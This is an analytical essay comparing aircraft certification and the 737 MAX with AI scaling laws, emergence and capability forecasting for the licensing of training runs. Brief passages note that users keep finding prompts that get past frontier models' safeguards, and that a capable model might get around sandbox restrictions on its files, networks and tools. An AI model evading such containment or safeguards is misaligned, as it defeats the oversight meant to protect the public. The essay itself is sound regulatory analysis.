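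Yet the FAA's forecasts have usually been right. Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft almost continuously, so statisticians can eventually compare the forecasts with the record. Downer concludes that the FAA is really relying on the record of earlier aircraft. It knows how safe the last design was, checks that the changes have not made the new one less safe, and expects about the same safety from it. Manufacturers help by changing very little from one design to the next. They waited until military aircraft had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before putting them in airliners.

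Engineers also learn from crashes. Downer describes how, after two de Havilland Comets broke up in 1954, investigators traced the losses to cracks at the corners of the windows, which pressure tests had failed to reveal. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Such a specific lesson stays useful only while new aircraft resemble earlier ones.

Downer's test case is Concorde, which differed from the usual airliner design in almost every respect. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights with one fatal crash, a far worse rate than ordinary airliners have. This rate is weaker evidence than Downer suggests, because with a single crash the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 1 in 9,000 flights and 1 in 2 million. Concorde does show how little anyone can learn from a small fleet. Downer makes the same point about the world's 400 or so reactors, which also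 differ widely in design.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini offer a good reason to think that advance assessment does more than Downer allows. They argue that disciplined development gives certifiers confidence that software contains no serious faults at all, which is different from confidence that it fails rarely. Let f be the probability that the software is free of such faults, and q the chance that it fails on any one flight if it is not. The chance of completing n flights without a failure is then

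f + (1 − f)(1 − q)ⁿ.

This probability never falls below f, however large n becomes. If certifiers are justifiably 99% sure that the software has no serious faults, there is at least a 99% chance that it will never fail during the life of the fleet. No amount of service by older aircraft with mechanical controls could justify that confidence in newly written code.

They need flight experience only for the remaining 1%. Their calculations suggest that past flights without failure can support a forecast for up to about ten times as many future flights. A thousand test flights could therefore justify the first months of service with a few aircraft, though not the hundreds of millions of flights that a successful type may make. Those first months justify a larger fleet for the next period. Rushby and colleagues call this "bootstrapping".

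This was a theory, and nobody had measured f, so the proposal was to ask certifiers what values they believed. The theory also agrees with much of Downer's account, since confidence in the whole fleet still has to come from experience in service. But it explains better than Downer's account how a new program can be safe on its first flight. Both accounts are weak in that they depend on people recognising when a change is important.

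### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 received its first type certificate in 1967, and the FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 as an amendment to that certificate. According to Downer, a modest update of such a familiar aircraft should have been easy to judge.

The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which made its nose rise too readily in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. The first version could move the tail 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later extended it to lower speeds and increased the movement to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on one sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the reading stayed high, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

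Boeing therefore had to forecast what pilots would do if MCAS acted by mistake. Pilots already knew a procedure for a tail that moved by itself. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had assumed they would recognise the problem immediately, pull the nose up and correct the tail, then cut the power to the tail's motor if necessary. On this assumption, Boeing classed the failure as "major" in normal flight rather than catastrophic, so the rule against single faults did not apply. Its test pilots had tried an unwanted tail movement in a simulator, but without the shaking control column and conflicting warnings that a broken sensor would also produce.

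According to a 2020 US House committee report, federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, but before the aircraft entered service, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. The FAA still approved the design. It also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and did not require simulator training for pilots who already flew the 737.

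On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The captain countered it more than twenty times before the crew lost control, and all 189 people on board died. A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they cut power to the tail motor and landed safely. A crew could make the response Boeing expected, but Boeing could not rely on a crew to find it in time.

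The FAA then ordered airlines to remind pilots of the procedure. Its analysts estimated in December that, without a design fix, the MAX fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, MCAS acted on another false reading, in Ethiopia. The crew cut the power as instructed but could not move the tail by hand at that speed. After the power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

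Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days, and the FAA did not clear it until November 2020. MCAS now compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high. Pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column, and they must train for it in a simulator. Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical controls without a command from the pilots.

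MCAS had done what its requirements specified. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) may therefore be right, in a narrow sense, that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. The mistake was in a forecast of how pilots would respond, which the standard was not designed to check. Boeing and the FAA had also treated MCAS as a small change. Downer observes in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* (2024) that regulators can demand less scrutiny for a "light modification" but can never define one perfectly.

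### When the design changes every year

AI developers can gather experience much faster than aircraft manufacturers. A popular model soon has an enormous number of users, and its copies are identical, even if two training runs of the same design would produce different models. But developers replace their leading models within a year or so, usually to add new abilities. If the old model could not help anyone make a pathogen and the new one can, the old model's safety record is no evidence of how safe the new one is.

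*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes statistical methods that let engineers count safe operation before a design change as evidence that the new design is safe, if they have grounds to believe the change was an improvement. For a self-driving car, an improvement means fewer accidents. But a single update can make a language model both more useful and more dangerous, so the developer would need separate evidence that the model had not become less safe.

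The first term in Rushby and colleagues' formula is little help either. Nobody has a complete specification of safe behaviour for a frontier model, and people keep finding prompts that get past its safeguards, so f is close to zero. That leaves (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as use grows. A developer would have to show that q was tiny, which is the problem Butler and Finelli could not solve.

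Even a good safety analysis can't support a strong claim if there is a fair chance that the analysis is wrong. Strigini (2025) gives an example in which analysts are 90% sure that a system fails once in 10 million missions, with a 10% chance that it really fails once in 100. The overall risk is

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³,

or one in a thousand. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the analysts are mistaken, so refining the smaller number would achieve nothing. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, use the MAX as an example of how badly wrong an advance assessment can be.

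Strigini proposes beginning operation under strict monitoring and letting a period without surprises reduce the doubt. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, adds that engineers can put a simpler safety system around the part that learned from data and verify that system by conventional methods. For a frontier model, the simpler system could be software that restricts which files, networks and tools the model can use. Engineers could inspect and test those restrictions before training starts, though a capable model might still get around them.

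## Scaling laws: what they forecast and why abilities do not follow from loss

An AI developer cannot rely on the record of earlier models the way an aircraft maker relies on the record of earlier aircraft. Its main forecasting tool is a scaling law, which it fits to the losses of smaller models. OpenAI reported that predictable scaling was a large focus of its work on GPT-4. A scaling law often forecasts a large model's loss quite well, but forecasting the model's skill in hacking or biology from that loss takes several more steps, and the forecast becomes unreliable over those steps.

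### The loss formula

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens of text. They then looked for a formula that would reproduce the final losses, and chose

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

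- L is the pretraining loss.
- N is the number of parameters in the model.
- D is the number of tokens it trains on.
- E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can always know which word comes next.
- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. A sets how large this term is and a sets how fast it shrinks as N grows.
- B/D^b is the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited sample of text. B and b work in the same way as A and a.

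Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to their results and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Theory for very simple networks suggested that a should be about one half, and the team hoped that better training methods would raise both exponents, a and b. The fitted values depend on the design and the data, unlike a physical constant such as the boiling point of sodium, so a developer who changes either has to fit the formula again.

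The team tested its method by training a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For these numbers the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, the last two terms shrink to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss is about 1.81. The loss has fallen by 0.12, and perplexity from about 6.9 to 6.1. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the larger run would need a hundred times as much, or about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little below the proposed licensing threshold of 10²⁶.

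These coefficients have since been corrected. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original team had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. One of the original researchers confirmed that the team's fitting software had also stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2,085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. They give a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for the run with ten times the parameters and text, so the hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.09 instead of 0.12. The advice to increase parameters and text in about equal proportion still holds after the corrections, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal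 Scaling* (2025). It follows whenever a and b are about the same.

A formula that fits known runs can still predict larger ones badly. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to the cheaper runs in the original data and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much compute. The predictions were clearly worse than when they fitted it to all the runs. Their more complicated formula did better than the Chinchilla formula on compute budgets up to 1,000 times larger than those they had fitted it to, though their largest model had only 2 billion parameters.

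The accuracy of a loss forecast also depends on how well the small runs are tuned. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted a scaling law to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, varying settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the weights. The law was not visible when only 4 or 16 combinations of settings were tried at each size, but it became accurate at 256. Even then, formulas fitted to separate samples of runs gave similar predictions near the data and increasingly different ones at larger scales, mostly because the estimates of E varied so much. An official checking a loss forecast could therefore ask how much larger the planned run is than the largest trial run, and how carefully the developer tuned the small runs.

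### Why a fall of 0.12 names no ability

The improvement in loss, whether 0.12 or 0.09, does not correspond to any particular new ability. Suppose that one token in 100,000 of the training text comes from writing about how to exploit software flaws, and that the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 1. The probability the model gives the right token would rise from below 1% to 37%, but this would lower the average loss by only 0.00004. A developer could forecast the average loss correctly to three decimal places without foreseeing this change.

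Chinchilla's results show that a lower loss does not improve all abilities equally. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, used about the same compute but had four times as many parameters and trained on much less text. The 2022 formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla was also better overall on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, where it averaged 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. It scored 11 points higher in computer security, the same in machine learning, and lower in college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Some of those drops may be due to chance, since some subjects have only 100 questions. Still, nobody could have predicted the gain in computer security from the two losses.

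*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) expresses the probability that a model gives a particular answer y to a question x as exp(−ℓ), where ℓ is the loss on that answer. The pretraining loss L does not determine ℓ, because L is an average over all the training documents, whose individual losses differ. If the training text contains nothing like the question, ℓ also depends on how well the model generalises. The formula for L also does not cover post-training.

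### From the probability of an answer to a score

Suppose that a developer could get past this problem and forecast ℓ for every question on a test. It still could not calculate the model's score. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained* *Elusive?*, worked out where the information disappears. They took five families of models and twelve multiple-choice tests, and measured for each question how closely the result followed training compute as the models grew. They did this at each stage of turning a model's probabilities into a score. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, this is what happened:

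1. They began with the log-probability of the right answer, compared with everything else the model could have written. For about 90% of questions its correlation with compute was above 0.75, on a scale where 1 means that every increase in compute raised it.
2. They turned the log-probability into an ordinary probability. This changes the numbers but not their order, so the rank correlation stayed the same.
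3. They threw away the probability on everything except the listed choices, and divided what the right answer had by the total that remained. Now only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75.
4. They scored the model 1 if the right answer had the largest share and 0 if it did not. This is accuracy, and its correlation with compute was lower again.

Predictability drops most when the calculation includes the wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.4 to the right answer on a four-choice question. If it splits the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong answer gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong answer, it answers incorrectly. The loss on the right answer is the same in both cases.

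For the same reason, a model can become more likely to give the right answer and score worse. Here are invented probabilities for one question:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 10% | 20% |
| Most tempting wrong answer | 6% | 30% |
| Other two wrong answers together | 4% | 10% |
| Any other text | 80% | 40% |
| Right answer's share of the four choices | 50% | 33% |
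| Score | 1 | 0 |

The larger model has learned to reply with one of the four choices, so all four become more likely. But it has learned a popular misconception faster than the truth, so it now gets the question wrong, even though the right answer's probability has doubled and its loss has fallen from 2.3 to 1.6. On a ten-question test with the other scores unchanged, accuracy would drop by ten percentage points.

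In the models studied, too, the probabilities of right and wrong answers usually rose together, but for any given probability on the right answer, the amount on the wrong ones could differ by many orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that these variations do not cancel out over many questions, because a shift from one wrong answer to another can change the score only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer. To forecast accuracy, a developer might have to forecast the probability of every wrong answer to every question. Schaeffer and colleagues thought this might be possible but did not show that it was.

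The study covered only fairly small models, with at most 13 billion parameters, and an overall score may still be predictable even if the correlation on individual questions is low. Most dangerous abilities also don't take the form of multiple-choice questions. A model helping a hacker, for example, has to get a long series of steps right, which distorts the relation between loss and success in another way.

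### The dispute over emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) listed 137 emergent abilities and concluded that nobody could predict such sudden gains simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo) argued that most of the suddenness came from how answers were scored. In its example, an answer is K tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are roughly independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^K. Suppose the answer has five tokens and p rises steadily with model size, from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95. The share of fully correct answers goes from 3% to 33% to 77%, which looks like a breakthrough, while the average number of wrong tokens falls steadily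 from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25.

They tested this on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the improvement looked gradual. When they used many more test questions, even the small models got a few sums completely right. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing ways of marking. An article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities in larger models.

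Other researchers think some of the jumps are real. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the dispute, objects that counting wrong digits is a poor measure of arithmetic. For example, 4,237 plus 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. The survey also notes that Wei and colleagues found that scores on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation from French, jumped even with partial credit.

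The most direct evidence for real breaks comes from Du and colleagues. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints throughout training. On eight of their twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems, models of every size did no better than chance until the loss reached about 2.2, after which scores began to improve. On the two exam tests, the break remained when they measured the probability of the right choice instead of accuracy. They therefore proposed defining emergence by loss instead of model size. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern in small models on an artificial task. Each ability appeared at about the same loss whatever the model's size, except in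 the smallest model on one measure.

A threshold like this holds only while the data stay the same. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Elhady and colleagues gave an English-language model further training in Basque. One version was trained on only Basque, and another on a mix that included 20% English. Both reached almost the same perplexity on Basque text, but the version with some English did much better on tests in Basque. Lourie and colleagues likewise treat equal loss as a sign of equal capability only between models trained on the same data, and add that those capabilities may be hard to know in advance.

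Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that draws on both sides. They trained many models that differed only in their random seeds, which set a run's starting values and data order. Near the size where an ability appears, some runs learned it and others did not, with few in between. This split remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy. The proportion of runs that learned the ability rose smoothly with model size. A researcher who trains one model at each size could therefore see either a sudden jump or a gradual rise, depending on the seeds.

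The mirage argument is right about many of the original examples, and anyone who reports a sudden jump should now check whether a finer measure removes it. But it doesn't explain the results of Du or Zhao and their colleagues, who used finer measures and still found breaks. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval problem that a model cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, so the break in that case must be real. We don't know how many dangerous abilities behave this way. Most of this evidence comes from school-style tests and toy problems. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found smooth scaling on only 39% of 46 ordinary tasks.

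### What a regulator would have to forecast

A regulator usually cares about the all-or-nothing score. Someone using a model to break into a bank, for example, needs the whole attack to work. So even if the sudden jump is only an effect of how researchers score the answers, all-or-nothing scoring may be the closest measure of the harm.

If the mirage view is correct, a developer could forecast the smooth quantity and calculate the rest, but the calculation magnifies small errors. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and the model gets each one right independently with probability p. The attack works 8% of the time if p is 0.95, 22% if it is 0.97 and 61% if it is 0.99. Even a forecast as accurate as 0.97, give or take 0.02, would leave the regulator unsure whether the attack would usually fail or usually succeed. A failed step doesn't always end a real attack, because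 an AI agent can notice it and try again, but then the developer also has to forecast how well the agent recovers.

On this view, a regulator could ask developers to report how far a model gets through a task as well as whether it finishes, and to run enough trials to detect rare successes. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of failing every question on a 100-question test, so the test would usually not distinguish it from a model that cannot do the task at all.

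If the breaks are real, measuring small models better may reveal nothing, because they don't have the ability yet. A developer could forecast the loss perfectly and still not know at what loss the ability will appear. Du and colleagues could see the threshold at a loss of 2.2 only because they had models on both sides of it. Once somebody has found a threshold, a developer using the same data could forecast when its next run will reach it and plan to test that checkpoint. It could not use a threshold from another company's model. The 2.2 in this study and Chinchilla's 1.94, for example, are not comparable, because the two teams used different text and divided it into tokens differently.

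If Zhao and colleagues are right that chance plays a part, the best forecast for a single run is a probability. Suppose 30% of runs that follow a given plan produce a model with a dangerous ability. A developer could do three full trial runs and still have a 34% chance of never seeing that ability. Developers can usually afford only one run at full size, so the regulator would have to test the resulting model to find out whether it has the ability.

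## Experiments on predicting particular abilities from smaller models

The dispute over emergence shows how forecasts of a model's abilities can fail. To find out how often they do, researchers have compared models trained at many different sizes. Two studies from 2025 seem to contradict each other. One found that most tasks followed no predictable trend, while the other forecast larger models' scores on twelve tests with an average error of about two percentage points.

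### Two studies that seem to disagree

Lourie and colleagues reached the pessimistic result by re-examining another team's data from models trained on several large collections of text and tested on 46 tasks. They looked for tasks where accuracy followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, because a straight line is easy to extend to larger models. They found 18 such tasks (39%). On the other 28, accuracy changed direction, jumped suddenly, fell as the loss improved, or varied too much to show a useful trend.

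Some trends also depended on which text the researchers used to measure the loss. To compare models trained on different collections, researchers have to measure the models' losses on the same sample of text. When the sample was web text, models trained on a collection called RedPajama seemed to improve sooner on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, than models trained on one called C4. The order seemed to reverse when the sample was computer code, although the models and their answers were the same.

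Lourie and colleagues then looked at ten tasks that a second project had also used, and found that three showed different trends in the two projects. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose smoothly in one project but not in the other, which had offered fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project's models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, which is a weakness of the experiment rather than a fact about the ability. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may overcome some of these difficulties.

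The optimistic result came from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, carried out 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens of text. They skipped the loss and predicted accuracy directly from training compute, using the formula

−ln Q = A/C^α.

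Here Q is accuracy, adjusted on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. C is training compute, and A and α are numbers fitted separately for each test. On an invented test where every tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q, accuracy might go from 0.4% to 6%, 25%, 50%, 71% and then 84%. The curve starts slowly, steepens and flattens out near the top, which a straight line could not reproduce.

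They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When they instead forecast a model's loss on the right answers and converted that into accuracy, the error was about three times as large, because mistakes in the first step grew in the second.

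### Why both can be right

The studies differed in both their questions and their tasks. Krajewski and colleagues chose twelve popular tests and trained on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics that suited them. Lourie and colleagues used 46 tasks, including many from BIG-Bench, the source of many early examples of emergence. They also counted a task as predictable only if its results fitted a straight line, which ruled out steep S-shaped rises.

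Krajewski and colleagues kept the model design and training method fixed, and in their main experiment they also kept the data fixed. When they trained models on C4 alone, the formula still fitted eight of the tests, but the models did no better than chance on code and mathematics. A developer could not have used the curve from one dataset to forecast those abilities in models trained on the other. Their forecasts also did not extend very far beyond the scale of the models used to fit the formula.

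The most important difference for licensing is that they excluded from the fit any run that scored less than five points above chance, because such low scores were too erratic. This is sensible for fitting a curve, but it means the formula can't forecast an ability until smaller models already have some of it. They acknowledge that each test has its own minimum amount of compute, below which forecasts can be unreliable.

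Together, the two studies suggest that a developer can often forecast how much better its next model will be at something its smaller models already do, if it keeps the same training recipe and does not scale up too far at once. They give much less reason to trust a forecast that an ability will remain absent, which is the kind a regulator would often need when deciding whether to allow a training run.

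### Measuring progress before a model can solve the problem

Several newer methods try to detect an ability before it shows up in a model's score. They rely on the fact that a model may make some progress on a problem it can't solve on its own.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied mathematics problems that require a written answer. They point out that none of the 46 tasks in the earlier data was of this kind. They used Pythia, a family of openly available research models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and let each model try every problem many times. Repeated attempts matter for misuse because an attacker may also be able to keep trying. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts.

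Forecasts of the largest model's success from compute were reliable only if the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of its compute. A second formula replaced compute with the probability that each model gave to a correct written solution. Its fitted values were stable even when the fit used models with about 100,000 times less compute than the largest, but its forecasts were about as accurate overall as those from compute.

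The longest successful extrapolation so far comes from giving small models help. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made tests easier by showing a model part of the solution, or by combining its predictions with those of a stronger "teacher" model that had the solution in front of it. They found that more help and more compute had similar effects on accuracy. Leaving out the limits they placed on the lowest and highest scores, their formula is

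accuracy = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₁ log₁₀ C + b₂H + b₃.

C is training compute, H is the amount of help, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ are fitted numbers. In an invented example with b₁ = 2, b₂ = 8 and b₃ = −46, a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP solves 0.2% of problems alone, 12% when H is 0.5, and 50% when H is 0.75. Researchers can estimate the effect of compute by comparing models of several sizes at the same level of help, even if all of them score near zero alone. They then set H to zero to forecast how a larger model would score without help. In this example, a model trained with 10²³ FLOP would solve 50% of problems.

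Van Adrichem and colleagues used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP to forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with 1,000 times as much. The larger model scored 25.9%, and their forecast was within 3 points. An ordinary formula fitted to the same smaller models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, using hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one family, an ordinary formula fitted to two small models predicted a score close to 100% for a model that scored 12%.

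This is good evidence that an ability can sometimes be predicted even when the score is near zero. But the method needs correct solutions, and its best result also needed a teacher that could use them. A laboratory could perhaps write solutions for known kinds of cyberattack, but not for an attack that nobody has thought of. Writing out some biological procedures would itself be dangerous.

All these forecasts except some of those by van Adrichem and colleagues concern models before post-training. *Before They Can Solve* (2026), by researchers at NVIDIA and two American universities, tries to predict which base models will make the best coding agents after post-training. It tested base models against records of successful work by post-trained agents. Its three methods ranked ten base models in nearly the same order as their post-trained versions ranked on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing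 real software problems. Such a ranking can help a company choose which model to develop further, but a regulator cannot use it to judge whether the best one will be good enough to be dangerous.

### Forecasts made during a run

Other methods forecast the later part of a training run from its beginning. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the records of 144 earlier runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. The network then predicted test scores for the rest of a new run from the scores in the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model assigned to 256,000 individual tokens.

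The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points. A conventional formula had an error of 3.56 points, even though it used the model's true future loss. The network also worked on models with up to 12 billion parameters and on tasks left out of its training. Its forecast ranges, meant to contain 80% of the results, contained 77.6%.

The network's error is small partly because scores on some of these tests vary little between models. On MMLU, using the average score from the training data as the prediction gave an error of 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the network. When Hu and colleagues used the network to predict which of two runs would finish with the better score, it was right 76.6% of the time.

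Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, had models read expert solutions instead of solving problems. At each token, the researchers recorded measurements such as whether the expert's next token was among the model's five most likely choices. They combined these measurements into a "proxy metric", a substitute for the test score. For one model with 7 billion parameters, they used the first 80,000 training steps to predict accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests at step 1.4 million, about 18 times further into training. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for predictions based on loss and 5.5 for those based on compute.

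Proxy metrics were also good for comparing training data. Patel and colleagues used them to rank 25 collections of text by how well a 1-billion-parameter model would perform after training on each. This took about 10,000 times less compute than an equally good ranking from smaller models' test scores would have. But the researchers did not forecast accuracy on hard reasoning tests or study agents, and different tasks needed different proxy metrics.

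The forecasts covered the following distances:

| Study | Starting point | What it forecast | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | Runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP | Runs up to 6.7 times larger | 2.0 on average |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | Runs of up to 10²⁰ FLOP, with hints | One run 1,000 times larger | Less than 3 on one test |
| Hu and colleagues | First 20% of a run | The rest of that run | 2.0 on average |
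| Patel and colleagues | First 80,000 steps of a run | The same run about 18 times further on | 2.4 on average |

None of these studies forecast a dangerous capability. Coding comes closest, since someone who can find and fix faults in software has some of the skills needed to exploit them. Van Adrichem and colleagues say that hints could help with safety tests but leave this to future work. They also note that one attempt by a frontier model at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack costs about $3,000 to $5,000, so few researchers could repeat it hundreds of times to measure a small chance of success.

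The methods that start partway through a training run cannot help anyone decide whether to begin it. They could help a regulator decide how soon to require the next test, if someone showed that they work for the abilities that matter.

### The same plan can produce different models

A type certificate covers every aircraft built to an approved design, but two training runs that follow the same plan can produce models with different abilities. In one experiment behind their explanation of emergence, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, varying only the random seed, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

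No model below a minimum size succeeded. Above that size, the proportion of successes grew gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success.

They found the same split in language models. Training a large model 80 times would cost too much, so they took an existing model with half a billion parameters, reset its final layers to random values, and trained 80 versions on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of models scored close to zero and the other scored 25% or more. But the distribution of training loss across the models had a single smooth peak, so a developer could have forecast the loss well without knowing which group its model would fall into.

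But guessing on a four-choice test gives a score of about 25%. The main difference between the groups was that one had learned to reply with a valid choice, which is far from a dangerous skill. A version with 1.5 billion parameters learned this every time.

A third experiment shows more clearly how chance can affect what a model learns. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn English statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a shortcut based on word order. They then tested the models on sentences for which the two rules gave different answers. Among the larger models, most learned the correct rule and scored 100%, but some, trained with different random seeds, learned the shortcut and scored zero.

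### Why an ability might appear by chance

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. In one task, the model read a string of tokens, then the same string without its last token, and had to supply the missing token. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. All ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned it, but at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

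The explanation involves attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how much it draws on each earlier token. Before a model learned the task, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Afterwards, one head concentrated on the token just before the current one, and another on the token the model needed to copy. This pattern is called sparse because only a few earlier tokens matter.

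To check whether these patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues took the first checkpoint that could do a task and copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the checkpoint before it. This closed most of the performance gap between the two. The rest of the earlier model could apparently almost do the task already, but its attention was on the wrong parts of the input.

An artificial task helps explain why this can happen so abruptly. The model reads 16 random bits and must predict whether the number of ones among a particular three of them is odd or even. Knowing two of the three gives no information about the answer, so a model that has found only two of the right positions still does no better than guessing. Its loss hardly changes for a long time and then drops suddenly. When the researchers pushed the attention heads towards the right positions, models learned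 the task almost at once. With 32 bits, models could learn only the simplest patterns in the training time allowed.

More heads also helped, perhaps because each one gives the model another chance to find the right pattern. This would explain why larger models learn such tasks more reliably. The copying experiment is strong evidence for the mechanism in the tasks it covers, but those tasks were simple and all the models had fewer than a billion parameters. Even within one task, a model learned different examples at different times. A broad skill such as hacking depends on many smaller abilities, and if a model acquires them at different times, its overall score may rise more smoothly than its score on any one of them.

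### What a few pilot runs can rule out

These results limit what a developer can conclude from trial runs done before the main one. If 30% of seeds gain an ability, as in the earlier example, there is a 34% chance that three independent trial runs will all lack it (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343). The developer would need nine runs to bring this chance below 5%. If three runs all lack the ability, the developer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 63% of seeds gain it.

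Pilot models are also usually smaller than the final one, which makes the problem worse if larger models gain the ability more often. If 10% of seeds produce the ability at the pilot size, there is a 73% chance that none of three pilot runs will show it. The final model could still have a 30% chance of gaining it.

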